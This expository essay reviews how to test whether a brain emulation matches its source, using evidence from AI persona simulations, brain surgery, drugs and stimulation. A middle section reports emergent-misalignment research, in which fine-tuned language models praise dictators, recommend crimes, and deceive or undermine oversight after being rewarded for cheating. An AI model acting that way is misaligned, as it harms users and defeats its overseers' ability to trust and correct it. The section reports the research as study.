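One answer tells the judge almost nothing, but after a thousand answers the emulation is usually caught. The reason is the same as with the 10,000 inputs, since random variation averages out and a constant difference doesn't. Brunet scores a copy from 0 to 1 by how hard it is to tell from its source:

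1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

By this measure, the same emulation scores 0.96 when the judge sees one answer and 0.11 when the judge sees a thousand, so a claim that a copy is indistinguishable from its source means little unless it specifies how long the test was. A human judge would do worse than the table suggests, because a friend knows Ines's habits only roughly and her answers in one conversation aren't independent. The table doesn't show whether one point on the risk scale matters.

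Researchers have tried tests of this kind on AI imitations of real people, the nearest available substitute for an emulation. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Judges ranked the volunteer's real replies and the imitations' replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers who had read a short profile chose some of the imitations at least as often as the real replies. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation's. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a copy can convince people who don't know the source.

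Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested whether people could tell someone they knew from an imitator in live conversation. In the first study, a person chatted by text for up to ten minutes with two friends, one of them pretending to be the other, and then had to pick out the real one. They discussed set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds. The team then built an AI system from the lead author's messages, personality scores and autobiography. When his friends and colleagues chatted with him and the system together, they picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds.

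Both results are compatible with guessing, but that doesn't show that the AI is a good copy. With only 20 rounds, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%. In the first study, the impostor was a different person and still won 13 of 30 rounds. If another person can pass a test that easily, an emulation's passing it would be weak evidence of fidelity. The organisers also barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, which would have been among the best ways to expose an impostor.

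The largest gap in this evidence is long-term contact. Brunet knows of no study in which judges dealt with an imitation of a person for weeks or months. He proposes trials lasting from ten minutes to six months, with strangers, colleagues and close friends as judges. The benchmark would be how much the real person changes over the same period. The emulated Ines who had lost a little of her caution satisfied the hospital but not her sister, and a trial with several kinds of judge would detect such disagreements.

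### A battery of tests

Linssen and Koene propose a large set of standard tests, because no single number can express how alike two brains are. Both belong to the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports research on emulation, and their paper takes it for granted that emulation will succeed. (Koene is the neuroscientist whom Muehlhauser interviewed.)

Some tests would compare the original network with its copy by measuring how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how closely cells fire together and how each network responds to a stimulus. These measurements would catch the false synchrony that comes from long time steps in a simulation. Predicting how a mismatch would affect a person is harder, because nobody can yet interpret spikes in general.

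Other tests measure what the person can do. Linssen and Koene list standard psychological tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, fitting pegs into a board, recalling an item seen several steps earlier, and naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. They would add tests of the person's particular memories and professional skills. Testers would score how closely the emulation's results match the source's, not how good they are. If the source was dyslexic, the emulation should be too, and an emulated Ines who solved mazes much faster than Ines had would count as a poorer copy.

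Each test has to be reliable, giving consistent results whoever runs it and whenever they run it. Testers can check this in part by splitting a test into halves and comparing the scores. Each test also has to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure and predicts how people behave outside the test. A vocabulary test could be highly reliable but worthless as a measure of Ines's caution. A shift with planted dangerous prescriptions would be more valid, but testers would need many shifts to get a reliable score. People also exaggerate and answer carelessly. Designers can include questions that catch some of this, but a copy with a reason to hide its loyalties would be harder to catch.

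Engineers could run the same emulation with different time steps or numerical precision and see which choices changed the scores, a check that living brains don't allow. But two versions could agree with each other and both be wrong about the brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of large-scale brain models, treats whether a simplified model matches the detailed model behind it as a separate question from whether it matches signals from a real brain. A low-compute emulation of Ines might match a high-compute one perfectly because both used the same wrong learning rule. The review adds that the choice of statistic for summarising brain activity can affect which model looks best.

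Zanichelli and colleagues also favour a suite of tests, including some in which experimenters disturb particular neurons, for instance with light, and compare the effects in the brain and the model. These disturbance tests could distinguish models that otherwise behave alike, like the two loops that reacted differently to the same drug.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion". Researchers have not agreed on which tests it should contain, which of them overlap or what scores would be good enough. A battery can cover only a sample of the situations a person might meet, and it measures the emulation at only one time. An emulation with faulty update rules might score perfectly in its first week and do worse later.

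Linssen and Koene's own argument casts some doubt on whether a faithful copy must pass a personality test. They expect being uploaded to change people's personality, needs and goals, so a perfect copy of Ines might fail because she was grieving for her body. They suggest testing people straight after the upload to reduce this confusion. But mistakes in the update rules would not have had time to show by then, and in later tests it would be hard to tell a faulty copy from a faithful one whose life had changed.

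Ines would also have to take every test before the scan destroyed her brain, including any that scientists later realised they needed.

### How well the source matches herself

She would also have to take each test more than once, because people don't give the same answers every time. Suppose Ines says yes to a question on 90% of days. Her answers on two separate days would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and so would her answer and that of a perfect copy answering independently. A faithful copy therefore can't be expected to match her more often than she matches herself, however good the scan. A program that always said yes would match her 90% of the time, but it would be less like her, because she sometimes says no.

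Studies of AI imitations show how much this comparison matters. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, a university news article about the original results, the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

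The team's 2026 revision shows what that figure leaves out, although the figure sounds close to a copy. The revision uses a newer model and adds survey answers to the interviews.

| How the answers were predicted | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| From demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| From the interview | 69.4% |
| From the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
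| By the same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations reached 92% of people's own consistency (72.8/79.5). But the most common answer reached 75% of it without using any information about the individual. It is more informative to ask how far a simulation got from the common answer towards the person's own consistency:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

Getting two-thirds of the way is a real achievement for a simulation made from interviews and questionnaires, but the simulations did worse at predicting behaviour. When people played economic games for real money, the interviews didn't improve the predictions, and no simulation of this kind did better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

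Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found worse results for other simulations of this type. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than using a language model to predict each person's answers, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One dataset was *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which records over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. When these people repeated 17 tasks, they matched their earlier answers with about 82% accuracy. By Ahn and colleagues' calculation, the language model reached 89.0% of that level and the average answer 92.6%.

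Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate how each person differed from it. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable over roughly four weeks, and the rest was noise that no copy could be expected to predict. Most of the stable part was specific to the question rather than a general tendency to answer high or low. Ines might be far more careful than most people about doses but far less careful about locking her car. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Training the models further on human answers made them worse at recovering it.

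*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 further studies of simulations of the same pool of people. Its accuracy measure is based on how close a prediction is to the person's answer, so predicting the average for everyone can score well. Its correlations measure how well the simulations capture differences between people, and Ahn and colleagues report that these averaged only about 0.2.

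Park and colleagues' better result probably came partly from how much information their simulations had. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions, and enough information to infer the answers to roughly another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues' model also did much better on questions about government policy than on the rest. Simulations like these seem to capture an individual where the records cover the question, and to give typical answers elsewhere.

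### Likenesses built from behaviour alone

More data might narrow these gaps. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) conjectures that a model trained only on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour could become indistinguishable from that animal without reproducing its circuits. He calls such models emulators, although Sandberg and Bostrom would call them simulations. He calculates that recording 15 rodents continuously for two years, at 128 places in each brain, would produce about as much data as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, by one estimate.

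Mitelut's argument starts from experiments in which researchers produce behaviour from outside the brain. By stimulating an awake patient's brain, surgeons can cause speech, vivid images or even a desire to act. Mitelut infers that behaviour depends on which pattern of activity occurs, not on how it came about. But in these experiments the living brain's own circuits turn a crude electrical pulse into speech. The experiments therefore show that an outside signal can activate those circuits, but not whether a model could do without them. He expects accuracy to improve as recordings become finer and longer, but he proposes a research programme and doesn't report a working model.

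If he is right, such a model could pass most of Linssen and Koene's tests. But it has no synapses to strengthen, so a match with Ines today gives no reason to think it would learn from a bad year as she would. It also has no receptors, so it couldn't predict how an alteration such as a drug would affect her, unless its training data happened to include her behavior on that drug.

Rare events are another difficulty. Suppose engineers trained a model on ten years of Ines's messages and recordings from a thousand of her shifts, during which no colleague of hers made a fatal mistake. If one later did, the model might well respond as a typical pharmacist would. An accurate emulation would respond through the same circuits Ines would have used, even though nobody had ever seen them respond to such an event.

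An inaccurate emulation might do no better than the behavioural model, and on ordinary days testers who saw only answers couldn't tell the three apart. But an emulation, unlike the behavioural model, has parts that engineers could compare with living cells, one cell type at a time, including how those cells change over hours and weeks.

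## What changing part of a brain or network does to the rest

Suppose Ines's emulation passes its tests and the hospital then asks for an adjustment, such as a calmer manner with junior doctors. Hanson expects such tweaks to leave her recognisably human, while Shulman warns that a long series of them could change what she cares about. Nobody can test either claim on an emulation yet, but surgery, drugs, electrodes and disease have changed parts of living human brains, and researchers have measured some of what happened to the rest.

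Four things could survive such a change or be lost, and some may survive when others don't. Memory is what Ines knows about her past and her ability to add to that knowledge. Skills are what she can do. Temperament is her usual mood and the way she reacts. Values are what she cares about and what she refuses to do. Her caution is partly temperament, because mistakes frighten her, and partly values, because she wants her patients to live. A drug might remove the fear and leave the concern, and anyone in the pharmacy might need months to learn which of the two had led her to catch errors.

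### Surgery

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied three adults without a working right hemisphere and one without a left. The four had their operations between the ages of three months and 20 years, and all had finished high school. The three without a right hemisphere had an average IQ of about 94, less than half a standard deviation below the population average of 100. They averaged 84 on perceptual tasks, about one standard deviation below the population average.

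Scores on tests of emotion and social skill varied, but none of the four patients was consistently impaired. They made small talk with the researchers and laughed at jokes, but also described difficulties in everyday life, such as having few friends or misreading non-verbal signals. The healthy comparison group had an average IQ of 99, but the team had chosen its members partly to match the patients' abilities, so the small gap between the groups isn't a finding.

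The team also scanned everyone's brain while they watched a short cartoon. Healthy people use one network of regions to think about what somebody believes or wants, and another to think about somebody's pain or hunger. Both networks normally span the two hemispheres. In the patients, the surviving hemisphere had both networks, and they were about as distinct as usual. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found the usual networks in six adults with one hemisphere who were scanned at rest, with more communication between networks than in healthy people.

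Adults' brains may be able to reorganise too. In *Case Report*, Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022) scanned a middle-aged man six years after a massive stroke led surgeons to disconnect one of his hemispheres. He was functioning well, and all seven networks the team examined in his remaining hemisphere communicated more with one another than they did in 20 healthy people.

*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization* summarises the record for children. It reports that 70% become free of seizures after the operation, that their cognitive skills don't get worse, that they regain some movement and feeling, and that their language may recover whichever side the surgeons operated on. *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* describes nine children who had lost anything from one patch of cortex to a whole hemisphere, and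 whose visual perception was mostly normal.

This is good evidence that skills survive, but it reveals little about whether the same person does. A patient operated on at three months had hardly any memories or settled temperament to lose. The older patients had both, but the study has no tests from before their operations. In many cases the diseased hemisphere may also have contributed little for years, with the healthy one having already taken over. The study also looked at patients who did well. *Patients Missing One Brain Hemisphere Show Surprisingly Intact Neural Connections*, Caltech's news article on the 2019 study, quotes a team member on people with "optimal outcomes" and says the researchers still hoped to follow children from before surgery to after it.

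Much smaller removals can do more harm. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, who had epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events, although his intelligence remained above average. He could still learn a skill. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. The usual explanation for his memory loss is that the surgeon removed the same structures on both sides, leaving no matching structure to take over.

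Surgeons now operate on one temporal lobe, and studies have tested patients before and after the operation. Elisabeth Sherman and colleagues pooled such studies in 2011 and found that verbal memory declined in about 44% of patients after surgery on the left side and 20% after surgery on the right.

Values may depend on tissue at the front of the brain. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole, showed little remorse and reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children. One had damage on both sides, and the other had it only on the right. The second case is hard to reconcile with the three people who lost most of the right hemisphere and turned out sociable and cooperative. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance or to how each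 team found its patients.

### Drugs and genes

Antidepressants are closer than surgery to the tweaks that Hanson has in mind.

In a placebo-controlled trial published in 2009, Tony Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults with depression to the antidepressant paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60), and measured how their personalities changed. After eight weeks, people on the placebo were a good deal less depressed, but their neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and upset) had fallen by only 0.18 standard deviations and their extraversion had risen by only 0.08. People on paroxetine changed 6.8 times as much in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally.

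The comparison between equally improved patients is the most useful part, because neuroticism questionnaires include questions about sadness and worry, and any treatment for depression would be expected to lower the score. Still, the patients rated themselves, and because they were ill at the start, some may have been returning to their earlier temperament.

Other kinds of treatment also change temperament. In 2017, Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies, mostly of psychotherapy but some of drugs, and found that personality traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most, and the type of treatment made little difference. A tweak that shifted Ines's mood by a third of a standard deviation would therefore have roughly the effect that half a year of weekly therapy has on some people, and few would say those people had been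 replaced.

Trials on healthy volunteers avoid the problem of illness. In 2023 Christelle Langley and colleagues reported giving 66 volunteers either the antidepressant escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. The drug had no clear effect on tests of attention and memory, but people taking it responded less to reward and punishment in a task where the better of two choices kept switching. This fits the worry about update rules, since a widespread chemical change altered how people learned from experience without clearly affecting their abilities.

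A single dose of a drug can also change people's values, including how much they will give up to avoid causing pain. Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers one dose of a drug or a placebo and had them trade money against electric shocks, some for themselves and some for a stranger. In results published in 2015, people on the placebo would pay about 35 pence to spare themselves one shock and 44 pence to spare the stranger. After the antidepressant citalopram, the amounts were about 60 and 73 pence. Both amounts rose, so the drug may have made people more averse to harm in general instead of kinder. Volunteers could not have told from the task which pill they had taken.

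Genes make permanent chemical differences between people, and most of these differences seem to do very little on their own. Linssen and Koene describe studies of more than 200,000 people that found hundreds of places in the genome associated with intelligence, each accounting for a tiny part of it. They also cite a finding that a single shared genetic factor explained, on average, over 58% of the variance across seven cognitive tests. The genetic influences on different skills therefore overlap heavily, so a change made to improve one skill could easily affect several.

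Their example of a gene with a known mechanism is COMT, which makes a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. They link a common variant of the gene to better working memory, but when Jennifer Barnett and colleagues combined the studies in 2008, they found that the variant had almost no effect on most cognitive tests. A brain that developed with the variant may also have compensated for it, which a newly altered brain would not have done.

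### Electrodes

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and send steady pulses of current through them. Doctors use it mostly for Parkinson's disease, often in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps hold back actions. The patient can turn the current off, so its effects are easier to isolate than those of surgery or illness.

In 2007, Michael Frank and colleagues tested fewer than twenty Parkinson's patients on a choice task with their brain stimulators on and off. People normally slow down when two options are almost equally good. The patients did too with the stimulator off, but with it on they decided faster on exactly those choices. Stimulation didn't change how well they learned from bad outcomes, whereas dopamine medication did. So the two treatments each disturbed a different part of decision-making, in people who were otherwise much the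 same as before.

The medication can have wider effects. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 French patients, some of whom took dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. They reported in 2018 that about half of those who had ever taken the drugs developed a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating within five years, compared with about one in eight of those who never had. The problems tended to fade after people stopped taking the drugs. Doctors had chosen who got them, so part of the difference may come from the patients, but few treatments show so clearly that a chemical can change what somebody wants to do.

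Stimulation lets doctors lower the dose of medication, so its net effect on behaviour can be the opposite of its direct effect. In the EARLYSTIM trial, French and German researchers randomly assigned 251 patients to stimulation with medication or to medication alone. In 2018, Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues reported that over two years, compulsive and excessive behaviours fell on average in the stimulated group and rose in the other. The patients knew which treatment they were getting, which could have biased their reports. A 2008 randomised trial of 123 patients by Karsten Witt and colleagues found no general decline in thinking after six months of stimulation, but patients produced fewer words when asked to list as many as they could.

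Some patients change far more than the average. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient who became manic with his stimulator on, spent wildly and got into trouble with the law. With it off, he was lucid but could barely leave his bed. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Such cases have contributed to a large literature on whether stimulation turns people into someone else. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues surveyed that literature in 2018 and found that most of it was speculation based on a few cases.

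### Dementia and what relatives notice

A questionnaire can show that neuroticism has fallen by half a standard deviation, but not whether the patient's family would care. *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, a 2015 study by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, surveyed 248 relatives of people with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease usually begins with memory loss. Frontotemporal dementia often begins with changes in behavior, so a considerate man may become rude or indifferent while he still knows everyone's name. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly destroys muscle control.

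The relatives reported how much the patient still seemed like the same person, and how much the patient's abilities and traits had changed. Frontotemporal dementia had the largest effect on perceived identity and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis the smallest. When Strohminger and Nichols modelled all the symptoms together, changes in moral traits such as honesty and compassion best predicted whether the patient seemed like a different person. Memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

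Each relative supplied both sets of ratings, so someone who felt they had lost their husband may have judged his honesty more harshly. Nobody had tested the patients' morals before they fell ill. Relatives' sense of who somebody is also may not predict how that person would behave at work. But the study does explain how the sister who talked to Ines's copy for an hour could reject it even though it had every memory.

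### Where the pattern holds

Put together, the human evidence suggests that the four things fail in different circumstances.

| Change | Memories | Skills | Temperament | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hemisphere lost, mostly in childhood | Not compared with before | Mostly kept, some weak | Not compared with before | No consistent social impairment |
| Inner temporal lobes lost on both sides | New ones almost impossible | Kept, and new ones possible | Mostly kept | No clear change |
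| Early prefrontal damage | Kept | Mostly kept | Changed | Badly impaired in two cases |
| Antidepressants | No clear change in short trials | No clear change in short trials | Calmer and more outgoing | Small shift after one dose |
| Dopamine drugs and stimulation | Mostly kept | Verbal fluency falls with stimulation | More impulsive in some patients | Priorities change in some patients |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Often kept at first | Decline over time | Changed | Changed |

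The amount of tissue affected is a poor guide to how well a brain tolerates a change. Molaison and the two people with early prefrontal damage tolerated large local losses badly, while antidepressants reach the whole brain and leave memory and attention almost untouched. It seems to matter more whether other tissue can do the same job, and how many other jobs the altered part supports.

The table also covers traits unevenly. Researchers measure skills carefully and temperament by questionnaire, but they hardly measure values at all, so a blank result for values usually means that nobody tested them.

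### A bad habit that spread through a network

Artificial networks allow experiments that nobody could perform on people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported one that has since led to many more papers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished language model; that is, they trained it a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for code, answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning about it.

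A model that learned to write insecure code also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. The rate depends heavily on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports it in 20% of answers to eight questions the team had selected and 6% of answers to 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

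As a control, the team trained a model on nearly the same flawed code but presented it as material requested for a security course, and most of the wider misconduct disappeared. This makes the original result hard to dismiss as ordinary damage, because the code had barely changed but now implied something different about the person writing it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car repair and other subjects. Training on bad advice in each subject produced broad misconduct, while training on good advice didn't. A model trained on bad car advice, asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave the model no bad examples, only higher scores for wrong answers. An employer who bred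 emulations by test scores would be giving them the same kind of signal.

Misconduct appeared only when at least a quarter of the health examples, or three-quarters of the code examples, were wrong. Wang and colleagues tested a more realistic fault by rewarding models for cheating on real coding tasks. These models didn't become broadly malicious, but they did deceive and undermine oversight more.

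Later work shows that the effect varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it in both training runs for only two of 12 openly available models. Those two were in the largest size group, above 200 billion parameters. The study compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. When given a sentence to finish that began with a betrayal of trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about going after the friend with a gun.

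Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried 13 narrow datasets on eight models and tracked eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out test questions from the subject the model had trained on. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ after it, their measure of the change is:

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This measure is the increase in bad behaviour after training, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that deceived on half the test items before training and scored 0.425 would deceive on about 71% of them afterwards. Averaged over datasets and kinds of misconduct, the models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero.

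The most susceptible model also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect damage. The least susceptible model's score may be due to the training method. This method adds small adjustable parts to a frozen network, and in 48 of that model's 64 layers it did not change one of the main pathways. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between susceptibility and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects.

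### Why it spreads and whether it can be undone

A model trained on human writing learns to continue the speech of many kinds of characters, including cruel and dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues propose that the misconduct comes from these characters. Making one of them more prominent is an easy way to produce bad advice, but it also affects what the model says on other subjects.

They tested this by breaking the network's internal activity down into about 2.1 million components, called features, and looking for those that grew stronger after bad training. One of them normally responds to toxic speech by disreputable characters. Raising it in the original GPT-4o caused misconduct, and lowering it in the badly trained versions reduced misconduct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in four open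 models. Raising one feature produced misconduct in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting features the other way brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories of villains and domination.

Working with one model of 14 billion parameters, Nadaf found a small set of directions in its internal activity that separates a reckless speaker from a careful one. He found them before any bad training and blocked them throughout it. Broad misconduct fell from 27.7% of answers to none, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the block prevented the misconduct by keeping the model from learning even the narrow habit. He was also unable to edit the disposition out of a model that already had it. His runs on the code data did not reproduce the security-course contrast in the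 models' answers, so that control may not hold at every scale.

Researchers disagree about whether the damage can be reversed. Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which nearly eliminated the misbehaviour on their main test. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the resulting model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal by the end of retraining.

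Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that such quick recoveries mean much. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. It seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round corrupted the model. They studied one model, so the finding doesn't overturn Wang and colleagues' result, but it shows that a model can seem to have recovered because of a superficial feature such as the length of its answers.

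Correcting one altered trait may leave others uncorrected. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two methods of steering the model's internal activity towards honesty raised the honesty score to between 75% and 79%, but reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to between 21% and 24%. Testing honesty alone would have missed the remaining misalignment.

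### Changes that stay local

Some changes to part of a network have little effect on the rest. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues adjusted the connection strengths in a single layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new answer even when the question was reworded, and its answers about other landmarks mostly stayed the same.

An edit can also change too little. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of factual edits to language models in 2023 and found that the models often failed to adjust the facts that follow from the new one. Similarly, an emulated Ines with one memory rewritten could remember a trip to Lisbon but be confused by photographs of it. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model edited repeatedly first forgets gradually and then collapses.

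The best case that the effects of training on conduct can be contained comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who saved each model every few training steps. The models usually learned the task first and became misaligned later. In the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, stopping at the last clean point kept an average of 93% of the task skill, with a range of 75% to 100%. A model counted as clean if their test found no statistically significant difference between it and the model trained on secure code, so a clean model could still differ slightly. Given prompts designed to provoke misconduct, one large model whose training was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

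Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while keeping clearly better conduct elsewhere. The two results are compatible if learning the last few per cent of a bad habit causes the bad conduct elsewhere, but nobody has shown that.

### What carries over to an emulation

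Living brains adapt around damage, so surgery looks safer than an edit would be. The man in Copenhagen had six years to adjust before his scan. An emulation with accurate update rules might adapt too, and at a thousand times human speed it would live through six years in just over two days. Ines would still have to live through those years, and she would be doing badly during them if she resembled most stroke patients. An emulation with faulty rules might never recover, or might settle into something new.

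The most important difference here between language models and brains is that the models have learned to imitate millions of writers, so a small change can bring out a villain they can already imitate. A human brain can act a part, but nothing suggests that it stores a second personality that could take over. Fine-tuning also adjusts a great many connections together in whatever direction improves the score, while a shift in one chemical signal isn't directed at any goal.

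Raising a single feature is a closer parallel to a drug, and it did change behavior on every subject. But Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates and kept the ten with the strongest effects. Nadaf's random directions had no effect. On this analogy, a tweak chosen for an unrelated reason would be unlikely to change whatever governs values. A search that rewarded results would be much more likely to, if cutting corners improved those results. The company that bred Ines for speed was in effect rewarding her copies for skipping the second check. If the security-course result applied to minds like hers, which is a guess, it would matter whether she saw skipping the check as a drill or came to think of herself as somebody who doesn't check.

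Unlike the patients in these studies, an emulation could be restored from a saved state, and its owners could run the altered version beside unaltered copies with the same past. Frank's tests of patients with the current on and off come closest to this in medicine. Comparing copies of an emulation would remove most doubts about selection, recovery from illness and the lack of tests from before the change. The comparison would need several copies of each version, because even identical copies would diverge a little within a day.

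The comparison reveals only the differences that somebody measures. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical scores on the standard eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight kinds of misconduct, most often deception. A single score for whether Ines was still herself could miss differences this large. Internal measurements might help detect them. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic feature was already stronger when 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still passed every test of conduct. Nobody knows what the equivalent measurement would be in a brain.

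For now, changing a part with a narrow function, such as part of the visual system or one side's control of movement, looks fairly safe for the rest of the person, provided that the other side or neighbouring tissue can compensate. Correcting a single fact looks safe in artificial networks but is untested in brains. Changes to chemical signals that help to set mood or learning have wider effects, and they alter temperament before anyone notices memory problems. Damage to the front of the brain can change a person's values, and training that rewards bad conduct can change a network's, even when the person or network still performs well on tests of ability.

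Making Ines less sharp with junior doctors, as the hospital wants, could also make her respond less to her own mistakes. An engineer would probably start by adjusting something like serotonin. When volunteers took the serotonin drug escitalopram for a few weeks, their memory was unaffected but they responded less to being wrong. A pharmacist needs to respond strongly when told she has missed a drug interaction.

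## Splicing and merging minds

If engineers made Ines respond less to her mistakes, her brain would still consist entirely of her own parts. Other proposals combine parts of different minds. Engineers could splice an emulation, which means giving it a new or replacement part that is artificial or comes from another brain. They could link two running emulations so that signals pass between them. They could also merge two copies that had lived apart, to get one emulation with the memories and skills of both.

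Each operation is hard because every brain stores what it has learned in its own way. People have the same brain regions in roughly the same places, but experience largely determines what individual neurons respond to. Suppose a few thousand of Ines's neurons fire together when she thinks of the blood thinner warfarin. A doctor who knows the drug equally well also has neurons that fire for it, but they can't be matched to Ines's by position or shape. A spliced part would therefore have to send signals that the rest of her brain could already use, and a link would need a way to translate between two brains. Two copies of Ines start with matching neurons, but their synapses then change differently, and a merger has to combine those changes without one copy's erasing the other's.

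### Replacing a part

The nearest thing to a splice in living people is an experimental implant for the hippocampus, part of the tissue that Henry Molaison lost. Signals in the hippocampus pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1, and then to other regions. According to *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, an implant that bypasses a damaged region has to send the next region the signals the damaged one would have sent. The developers use a model that predicts the firing of CA1 neurons from that of CA3 neurons. The model reproduces input-output behaviour, much as Koene proposes for emulation, and doesn't represent what any signal means.

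A review of such implants, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, reports that the model accurately predicted CA1 firing in eight people with epilepsy. It adds that stimulation patterns based on a patient's own activity work better than random pulses of the same strength and frequency.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of things. Their 14 patients already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. While each patient studied pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, the team recorded the neurons and identified the activity specific to each category. In a later session, the team played these patterns back as four seconds of electrical pulses while the patient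 studied pictures, then tested which ones the patient recognised.

Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with nearly twice as many improvements as declines. In patients with poor memory who received pulses on both sides of the brain, it changed in 37.9% of combinations, with more than four improvements for every decline. Roeder and colleagues say that their patterns were not very accurate. A pattern for a category such as "tool" is also much less specific than a memory of one particular hammer.

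These experiments all sent pulses into a hippocampus that was still at least partly working, so none of them replaced a brain region. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another review, calls current approaches "still largely exploratory". *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* argues that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus, because disease may eventually destroy the networks that simpler stimulation relies on.

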